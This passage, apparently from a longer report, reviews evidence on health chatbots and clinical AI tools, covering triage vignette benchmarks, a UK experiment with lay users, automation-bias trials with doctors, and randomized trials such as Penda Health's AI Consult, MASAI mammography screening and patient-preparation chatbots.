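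Prose answers were not generally better either. In an earlier experiment with 17 scenarios of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three of five models chose emergency care for asthma in 0% to 24% of replies when they had to pick a letter, and in 100% when they answered in prose. But across the 60 original vignettes, the models were right in 81.8% of replies to the original message and in 78.7% when they answered the patient's words in prose. The researchers have since dropped their claim that natural conversation rescues triage, and changed "not model capability" in their title to "not only model capability".

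Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the cause of such failures in the internal activity of three smaller models. They could use that activity to tell emergencies from other cases about equally well whether or not the message asked for a multiple-choice letter. The signal was weaker at the point where the model produced its letter. Multiple choice raised accuracy in two of the models and lowered it in the third, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct for the format.

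### What OpenAI and the original researchers answered

An OpenAI spokesperson also objected to the format, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access at the time.

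The rerun gives this objection some support. Of the prose replies, 60% gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that stops after one reply scores an opening question as if it were the final advice. But OpenAI's objection concerns what might happen in a longer conversation, where a follow-up question helps only if the patient answers it correctly and in time.

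Before publication, reviewers raised the single-letter answer format with Ramaswamy and colleagues, who replied that it makes scoring reproducible and listed it as a limitation. They ran no tests with other wordings. They also argued that tidy, complete cases probably make a chatbot look better than it is, because real people leave things out. The rerun suggests that the writing style does not have this effect, since the models did slightly better with a patient's words and a one-letter answer than with the original message (84.4% against 81.8%). Accuracy did fall when facts were missing. With prose answers, it was 84.7% when the vignette included measurements and 72.6% when it did not, and most people at home have no blood tests to report.

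Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says that people need not give up AI health tools and that the researchers plan to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health. OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT, a space for sharing medical records, according to CBS News's *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* The January results may not describe what people use now.

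### Newer tests

General chatbots missed far fewer psychiatric emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write 112 vignettes at four levels of urgency, which a psychiatrist then checked. Another model turned each one into a message from the patient or a relative. The 15 chatbots under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 replies (5.5%), always by one level. Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes, and two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time. Among the vignettes that at least three-quarters of the raters called emergencies, the chatbots' under-triage rate was 8.1%.

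The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. When the patient needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots were right only 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to overstate urgency the most. A low miss rate is therefore not enough to show good judgment, because a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss an emergency.

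ChatGPT Health had the opposite pattern, with its best results in the middle of the scale. Weilnhammer and colleagues think this may be because the products, their intended users and the information supplied differ. They also cite a test in which OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies overall in the vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote. The rate was 25% when the message had only symptoms and zero when it included measurements. Clinicians usually have those measurements, so the same error rate in a test could mean less danger in a clinic than at home.

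The psychiatric messages contained every fact needed to judge the case, and half of them were longer than 560 words. Two of the authors work for Microsoft, which sells its own health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

Newer models also differ from one another on lung problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, the under-triage rate for high-risk questions was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each rate is based on 50 replies, so 8% is four replies.

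*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools meant for patients, using 10,030 emergency department records. GPT-5.2 with written instructions under-triaged 13.1% of cases. The other tool, which used a statistical model to set the urgency and asked patients fixed yes-or-no questions, under-triaged 29.8%. The right answer was the level a triage nurse had recorded on a five-level scale after seeing the patient and taking vital signs that neither tool received.

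GPT-5.2 gave a lower urgency level to 67% of the patients whom nurses had put at the most urgent level. This rate should not be ranked against the 52% under-triage rate for ChatGPT Health, because the tests used different scales. Nearly all of the patients GPT-5.2 rated lower moved down by one level, and patients at the second level of that test's scale are still high-risk emergency patients. Their position is very different from that of an asthma patient who waits until tomorrow.

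Every patient in the records had also been admitted to hospital, and only 43 of the 10,030 cases were at the two least urgent levels. The test therefore can't show whether it would be safe to follow either tool's advice to stay at home.

OpenAI's own test, HealthBench, scores each reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation, not against a single right answer. Another language model adds or subtracts points for each criterion. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' replies to their reviewers, 262 doctors listed the types of situation that became the test's 5,000 conversations. When OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025, its GPT-4o model scored 32% and its o3 model 60%. The criteria can reward a sensible question or a clear explanation, which a test answered with a letter from A to D cannot. However, the total score can rise even if advice on emergencies gets worse, and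 OpenAI sells a product that its own test is used to assess. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, which covers emergency referrals, but the product's crisis banner was still unreliable.

### Cases that doctors wrote for other doctors

*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports results from the latest version of NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), a benchmark that tests chatbots' replies to 100 cases. A panel of 29 doctors, 23 of them specialists, developed the standard for judging the replies. The potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5, the best model, to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, the worst. Klaus and MacCarthy treat these rates as a threat to people who ask chatbots about their health.

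Primary care doctors, not patients, wrote the NOHARM cases as questions to specialists about real patients. A doctor had already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and decided that the case was hard enough to need a second opinion. The replies were recommendations to a clinician, such as which test to order or which drug to stop. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, about three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a test. A patient at home can't order most tests. In that version, the best models did better on safety than generalist doctors who took the same test.

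The rates can't be applied to the public, and it isn't clear whether they would be too high or too low. Most questions that people ask a chatbot are probably easier than those a doctor sends to a specialist, which would lower the rate. But people describe their problems less completely than doctors do and have no clinician to reject a bad suggestion, which would raise it.

Applying the rate directly to chatbot users gives an implausible result. By OpenAI's count, which Mount Sinai cites, about 40 million people a day were using its chatbot for health information in early 2026. If 8.9% of them suffered severe harm, that would be nearly 3.6 million people a day. Heerschap and colleagues put visits to US emergency departments at 155.4 million in 2022, or about 426,000 a day. Many of the 40 million live outside the US, but severe harm to more than eight times as many people as visit US emergency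 departments would be hard to miss. NOHARM measures harm that could follow if someone acted on the reply, and it is more useful for comparing models that doctors might consult than for estimating how many users are harmed.

### What written cases can and cannot show

Written cases can reveal gaps in a chatbot's knowledge that a patient could not notice. Heerschap and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 five cases of a rare and dangerous clotting disorder, 20 times each, and it named the disorder as the most likely diagnosis in only six of 100 replies. They add that doctors seldom diagnose the disorder without blood tests either. For stroke, GPT-5.2 named the right condition in 63 of 80 replies.

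Repeated runs also measure consistency, which is separate from accuracy. When Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 vignettes 20 times each, the tool with the statistical model gave each vignette the same urgency level every time. GPT-5.2 gave its usual answer in 85% of runs, but it was more accurate on the hospital records.

A fixed set of vignettes is probably most useful for comparing one version of a model with the next. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, which used the cases of 37 emergency patients, ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 15 cases and ChatGPT 4.0 in eight. But in the psychiatric test, the newer of two Gemini Pro models recognized one fewer of the 28 emergencies, although its overall accuracy was 25 percentage points higher. A company could run such a test before each update and hold back a version that does worse. The vignettes would need to stay private, because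 developers could otherwise train their models on the answers.

Tests on written cases don't show what people type. Even when researchers simulate a conversation, the simulated patient tends to be unusually helpful. In the study by Heerschap and colleagues, the language model that played the patient for GPT-5.2 gave short, direct answers and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of them. For the other tool, any symptom missing from the hospital notes counted as a "no". Real patients might be unsure about a symptom, such as whether their breathing is worse than yesterday.

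Vignettes also end with the chatbot's advice, so they don't show whether a patient can or will follow it. The young man with diabetes might get a good reply that tells him to check his ketones now and go to the emergency department if they are high. That advice protects him only if he has test strips at home, reads the result correctly and is willing to go. Bean and colleagues found that tests on models alone do not predict how well people do when they use the same models.

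## Experiments with members of the public on invented cases

Researchers can study what people do with a chatbot's advice by giving members of the public a written case, asking them to imagine the symptoms are their own, and letting them use the chatbot before they decide where to seek help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind than any before it, and one that included a comparator, which most tests of chatbots lack.

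### How the experiment worked

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person received up to two of ten scenarios, which addressed the reader as "you" and ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Every scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones.

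Participants chose the service they needed (self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance) and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and naming any one of these counted as correct.

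The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers), and participants did not know which model they had. The control group could use any source they would normally turn to at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS). Each group supplied 600 answers.

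### Where the right answers got lost

The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no person involved. This makes it possible to check whether a correct answer from the model reaches the participant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
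| Relevant conditions each participant named, on average (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in about 69%. Participants then wrote one down in no more than 34.5% of cases, whichever chatbot they used. The rate fell by about 26 percentage points before the chatbot made its suggestions and by at least 34 more afterwards. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named one least often.

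The control group did better. According to The Decoder, 47% of its answers named a relevant condition. Its members were also more likely to name a dangerous condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

The chatbots made no clear difference to participants' choices of care. Across all four groups, about 43% of answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so even a participant who followed their advice exactly would often have been wrong.

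The choice of care matters more for health than the name of the condition. Someone with bleeding around the brain can call an ambulance without knowing what the condition is called. In a plain-language summary, Bean and colleagues write that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The experiment supports this for naming conditions. For choosing care, it found no noticeable benefit from the chatbots, but with 600 answers in each group it could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points in either direction.

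### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the chatbot needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. The Decoder describes one participant who did not say where the pain was, after which Command R+ missed the gallstones.

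The chatbots also made mistakes. In two cases, a chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and also the Australian emergency number, although all the participants lived in the UK. In the most serious example, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

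Getting several suggestions at once made it harder for participants to use the good ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

Some participants asked the chatbot narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful its replies could be. Two seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But others noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it, despite their lack of medical training.

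### Why exam scores and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers often cite scores on medical exam questions as evidence that a model is safe to use. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on 236 licensing exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants who used it scored below 20%. A high exam score on a condition also did not mean that participants would do well on that scenario.

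An exam question supplies all the important facts and a list of possible answers, so it tests whether the model has the knowledge, which it already had. The comparison is weaker for some conditions because they had very few questions (six for tinnitus, ten for bleeding around the brain), which makes their scores too rough to predict much. The small number of questions might hide a modest relationship, but it cannot explain so large a drop from the exam to the conversation.

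The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients chose the right care in 57.3% of cases, almost the same rate as the models alone, and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. A developer who relied on this test would have expected people to name a relevant condition nearly twice as often as they did.

The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right care or all ten chose wrongly, whereas real participants disagreed with one another. The simulated results only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real participants would choose the right care, and did not predict those in which they would name a relevant condition.

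### Objections to the experiment

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt that people would benefit to the same extent. In their study, the models alone already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could add very little, and any large gain would have to come from better conversations with users. A more knowledgeable model could help a great deal with the choice of care, where the models alone were right 56% of the time.

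The participants were not ill, so they felt none of the pain or fear that might have made them more careful or less able to think clearly. If a chatbot asked about something the scenario left out, such as whether the pain got worse on bending forward, the participant had to guess or ignore the question, which would put a chatbot that asks good questions at a disadvantage. But participants also had an accurate written description in front of them, while a real patient has to notice the symptoms and describe them. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger.

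Participants received £2.25 each, and some may have rushed. But the control group received the same amount, so rushing would lower everyone's scores and can't easily explain why people with chatbots named fewer conditions. Similar numbers of people from each group dropped out after the opening survey.

Bean and colleagues used only ten scenarios, and collecting 2,400 answers does not make up for that. They chose common conditions whose symptoms people may recognize, and they note that results could differ for rare ones. A chatbot might be most useful when a search engine gives the person no helpful information.

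The control group would also be different today, because people who "search as usual" would often read Google's AI-written summaries. Researchers running a new experiment could block those summaries, but then the control group would not be searching as people do at home. If they left the summaries in, they would be comparing one AI tool with another.

### Experiments with other tools and newer models

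A trial in China addresses several of these objections. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for an experiment with 6,360 adults and 48 invented cases. Each person guessed the cause and chose a level of care unaided, then looked for information with either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. This lets the researchers measure how much each tool changed people's answers. The registry lists the trial as completed but has no results.

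Its rules for excluding people could distort the comparison. The researchers drop chatbot users who finish in under 360 seconds, but search engine users only if they finish in under 180. They also drop people who answer "don't know", although a real patient might well give that answer after a confusing conversation. If more people in one group answered "don't know", dropping them would make that group look better than it was.

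People may make better use of symptom checkers, which ask fixed questions, than of chatbots. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or a symptom checker called Ada. The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada and went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT. Both groups could reconsider their choices, so reconsidering alone can't explain Ada's effect.

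Ada alone was right in 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%. Its users therefore gained about two-thirds of what they would have gained by always following it. But they saw only a results screen and did not describe the symptoms or answer Ada's questions. So the trial tested whether people accept good advice, but did not include the stage where participants in the UK experiment omitted important symptoms.

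Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the two tools. Some trusted Ada because it was an approved medical device, and one called it "a database that doesn't lie". Many similar products would not deserve that trust. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* and found that symptom checkers gave the right advice on urgency in 11.5% to 90% of cases. The range was 57.8% to 76% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for people without help. Advice from the worst symptom checkers could easily make a person's decision worse.

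A chatbot could also recover some of the missing information by asking for it, since people who want to know the cause of their symptoms may not realize which details matter. Qualitative evidence in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) suggests that people value these questions even when they delay the answer by several turns. The questions could help the chatbot reach the right answer, but the person might still not recognize it among the chatbot's other suggestions, which is the step where participants in the UK lost the most correct answers.

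### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked 300 people without medical training to judge answers to medical questions. A doctor on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the doctor's answers from the model's, and they considered even the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid as the doctor's.

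An inability to judge medical advice could explain both this result and the UK experiment, in which people often failed to use a chatbot's correct suggestions. The two findings may appear to conflict, but a person who cannot judge advice will accept some bad suggestions and reject some good ones.

People say they trust doctors more than chatbots. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviews experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Most of this evidence concerns people's intentions rather than their observed behavior. The difference may come from the name attached to the advice, since participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues could not tell from the text which advice came from a doctor.

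Developers usually add a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tests how such warnings affect people who read prepared health conversations with a chatbot. It measures their trust in chatbots, both on its own and compared with ordinary search, and their confidence about when to rely on the tool. These measures would not show whether a warning helped readers tell good answers from bad ones or lowered their trust in both equally.

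*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment that Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised the accuracy of people without medical training by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

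If those averages held in general, the AI would need to be right in about 62% of cases before such people gained more than they lost. This threshold is only a rough guide, because a person can compare an explanation with a rash they can see, but not with a pain in the chest.

### What wrong advice does to clinicians

In the skin experiment, experienced doctors mostly stayed accurate when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. The doctors resisted its errors less if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. The software in the Nairobi clinics comments only after the clinician has entered a plan, which is the safer order by this evidence. Patients tend to ask before they have formed an opinion. In the interviews by Kopka and colleagues, people who felt sure about their symptoms usually decided for themselves, and those who were unsure looked for help.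 The people most likely to ask a chatbot are therefore those with no firm opinion to compare with its answer.

Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

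The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so the difference between the groups understates the effect of an error. If the second group did as well as the first on the unaltered cases, they were right in only about 62% of the altered ones. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice but had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would do better without the tool.

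Researchers have also begun to test remedies on doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial, with 72 physicians, that tested a prompt meant to make them examine the AI's recommendations more carefully. A hospital that found such a prompt useful could build it into its own software, but the company that makes a chatbot used at home would decide whether to add one.

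Clinicians also fail to make full use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors with a language model did not reason significantly better than doctors with their usual resources, although the model alone did better than the doctors who used it. But in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on cases of joint and immune disease, and those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, no student found the answer unaided and 85.3% found it with the model. The students probably knew enough to describe the cases properly and to recognize a good answer, the two steps at which the public had trouble.

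Most of these experiments observe people early in their use of a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials in which an algorithm assisted people, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 accounted for how people change with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi divide a tool's total effect into the effect of first having it and the further change once people are used to it. These can have opposite signs, so a tool that helps at first may do harm later, or the reverse.

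Each person in the UK experiment worked through at most two scenarios, but someone who has had sensible advice from a chatbot about ten minor complaints may check its eleventh answer less carefully.

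## Randomized trials and clinic studies with real patients

Nobody in the UK experiment was ill, so it could not measure whether a chatbot's advice made people's health better or worse. Studies of real patients can measure this if the researchers choose a suitable outcome, follow people for long enough and keep in touch with most of them. Trials of tools used by clinicians have mostly done this better, though even a careful trial may find no benefit.

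### Large trials of tools for clinicians

Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network, tested AI Consult in a randomized trial in 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,691 patients at 16 of Penda's clinics. The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma, rather than the patients. For 52 of the officers, the software commented on their plans with its green, yellow or red light. The other 51 used the same record system with the comments switched off. If the researchers had randomized patients, officers could have applied the software's advice for one patient to others who were meant to be treated without it.

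The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14, and kept trying daily if nobody answered. An independent panel of doctors, who did not know the group either, decided whether each event counted as a failure. The researchers lost touch with only 90 patients.

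Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the software and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favors the software, but this interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

The raw rates lean slightly against the software while the adjusted figure leans towards it, probably because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the software group's patients and 401 of the control group's, and another supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between the clinics.

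Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the software prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but the true figure could range from 13 fewer failures to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The confidence interval just rules out an effect that large, but the trial could have missed a smaller benefit. During the trial, 27 patients were admitted to hospital and six died, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the software. The researchers caution that they could not have detected rare harms, and that reliable figures on hospital admissions and deaths would have needed more than 100,000 patients.

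The software did improve the clinicians' records. A panel of doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis, an appropriate treatment plan and thorough notes were each about 70% higher with the software. An earlier study of 40,000 visits in the same network had found similar gains with an almost identical tool, along with fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. To explain why the trial did not find healthier patients despite these gains, Agweyu and colleagues suggest that 14 days may have been too short, that the clinics already had high standards, and that much of what decides a patient's recovery happens outside the clinic.

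Clinicians also often failed to act on the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6%. Correct advice therefore often failed to reach patients here too, even though trained clinicians were reading it.

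The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) followed people for much longer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomized 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images and helped them find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are breast cancers that screening did not catch and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

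The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (roughly 93). MASAI was a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The best estimate was 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The whole range was within the margin, but the trial did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. Screening with AI support caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and gave the all-clear to the same share of healthy women.

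Other figures from MASAI have been published because the researchers analyzed the trial in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, gives the interim result for the first 80,033 women, in whom screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference was not quite statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with 44% less reading work for radiologists.

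Even a trial of this size leaves the most important question open, because two years is too short to show whether fewer women die. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble. According to the European paper, most were worth finding, since they were mainly small, invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, says the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload, which might let them see other patients sooner.

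### Chatbots that prepare patients for a clinic visit

Many patients at large Chinese hospitals go straight to a specialist without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA questions the patient for about three and a half minutes, then writes the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomized 2,138 people to use PreA alone, to use it with an assistant's help, or to see the specialist as usual. About a fifth were relatives or carers accompanying a patient.

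Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not, a reduction of 28.7%. On a five-point scale, patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without. Specialists rated the report's value for coordinating care at 3.69, compared with 1.73 for the control group's reports. The control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, which makes that last difference less impressive.

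The researchers took all of these measurements on the day of the visit, and none is a health outcome. A shorter consultation could relieve a crowded hospital, or it could give the specialist less time to notice a problem. Someone would have to check on the patients weeks later to find out.

Tao and colleagues looked for one possible harm, that specialists might simply adopt the chatbot's opinion. In their analysis, they could not distinguish the notes of specialists who had read a PreA report from the notes of those who had not. This is some reassurance about copying, but it does not show that either set of notes was right.

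They also conclude that PreA can operate autonomously, since people who had an assistant's help did no better than those who used it alone. But the assistant's role was to guide people through the chat, and every patient then saw a specialist. The result shows that patients could manage the chatbot on their own phones, but it gives little evidence about what would happen if they used it and then stayed at home.

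Brodeur and colleagues' Boston study of AMIE had even closer supervision, with a doctor watching every chat. It had no comparison group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. Of the patients the researchers contacted, 140 agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 of those went on to their appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors read each patient's record to establish the final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and first on the list in 56%.

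These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so it rested on a clinician's judgment, and most of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before the appointment. Of the clinicians who had read the list and completed a survey, 57% thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses it was scored against. Its accuracy was slightly lower, but still high, for the 46 patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test.

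No supervising doctor had to stop a chat. Doctors spoke up three times: once to check for an emergency, which the patient didn't have, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because 100 chats are too few to rule out an uncommon danger. If 3% of chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The researchers also switched to a smaller, faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, partway through, so the 100 chats cover two versions of AMIE.

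The clinic had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers also excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. Patients needed a computer because the supervision did not work on a phone. Brodeur and colleagues say no one has yet studied AMIE's ability to send a real patient to emergency care, which is the ability that matters most for the man with the tight chest.

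### From 5,960 volunteers to 59 appointments

Google has also studied a chatbot that prepares people for appointments, without involving a clinic in the study. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparison* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) recruited adults in the US through the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. It randomized volunteers to a structured chatbot, which had two versions, or to a plainer chatbot running on the same model with minimal instructions. The structured chatbot asked about the visit, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary.

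| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Agreed to take part and got a chatbot by chance | 5,960 people |
| Started using it | 1,656 people |
| Had a conversation that the researchers could analyze | 802 people, with 866 conversations |
| Finished all the steps | 500 conversations |
| Answered the survey straight afterwards | 460 conversations |
| Answered the survey 14 days later | 95 conversations |
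| Had seen a clinician by then | 59 of the 95 |

After the first survey, 73.8% of people who had used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who had used the plain one. They were also more confident that they knew what to ask (81.4% against 67.1%).

The chatbot with structured instructions worked better than the one with minimal instructions, but no group wrote a list of questions on paper, so the results don't show whether either chatbot is better than a written list. Earlier research had already found that printed question lists encourage patients to ask more.

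Drop-out can also mean that randomized groups are no longer alike when researchers analyze only the people who stay. Nearly three-quarters of the volunteers never opened their chatbot, and the researchers excluded conversations that were empty, unrelated to health or started outside the study's entry point. Among the remaining conversations, 35.2% of those with the structured chatbot were about a specialist appointment, compared with 22.7% of those with the plain one. Appointments for a new, pressing problem made up 12.0% and 22.0%, respectively. Someone with a specialist appointment next week may well feel more prepared than someone with a sudden pain, whichever chatbot they use. After Tan and colleagues adjusted for the type of visit, the structured chatbot still had an advantage on three of the five survey questions.

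The last two rows of the table matter most for health because they cover what happened at the appointment. Of the 59 people who had seen a clinician, 46 had used the structured chatbot and 13 the plain one. About 70% in each group said they had raised the topics they had prepared. The groups are too small to show whether the type of chatbot made a difference.

The heavy drop-out is partly a finding about consumer tools, since people commonly try a free app and forget about it. It also reflects how hard the researchers tried to reach participants. The Kenyan team phoned patients until they answered, while Google's participants got a notification in the app.

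Three doctors also rated 272 of the finished conversations without knowing how the study worked. They judged the structured chatbot's help comprehensive in 67.2% of cases and the plain chatbot's in 50.6%. They rated more than 90% of each chatbot's conversations as safe. These ratings could be too high, because the doctors saw only finished conversations, and some people may have given up when the chatbot repeated itself or missed the point.

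The doctors' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with the patients' own, so a patient could feel well prepared after a conversation that the doctors rated poorly, or the reverse. This fits the earlier experiment in which people without medical training rated a model's inaccurate answers about as highly as a doctor's. Companies therefore can't use satisfaction scores as evidence that their chatbots give good medical help.

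### Therapy chatbots and their comparators

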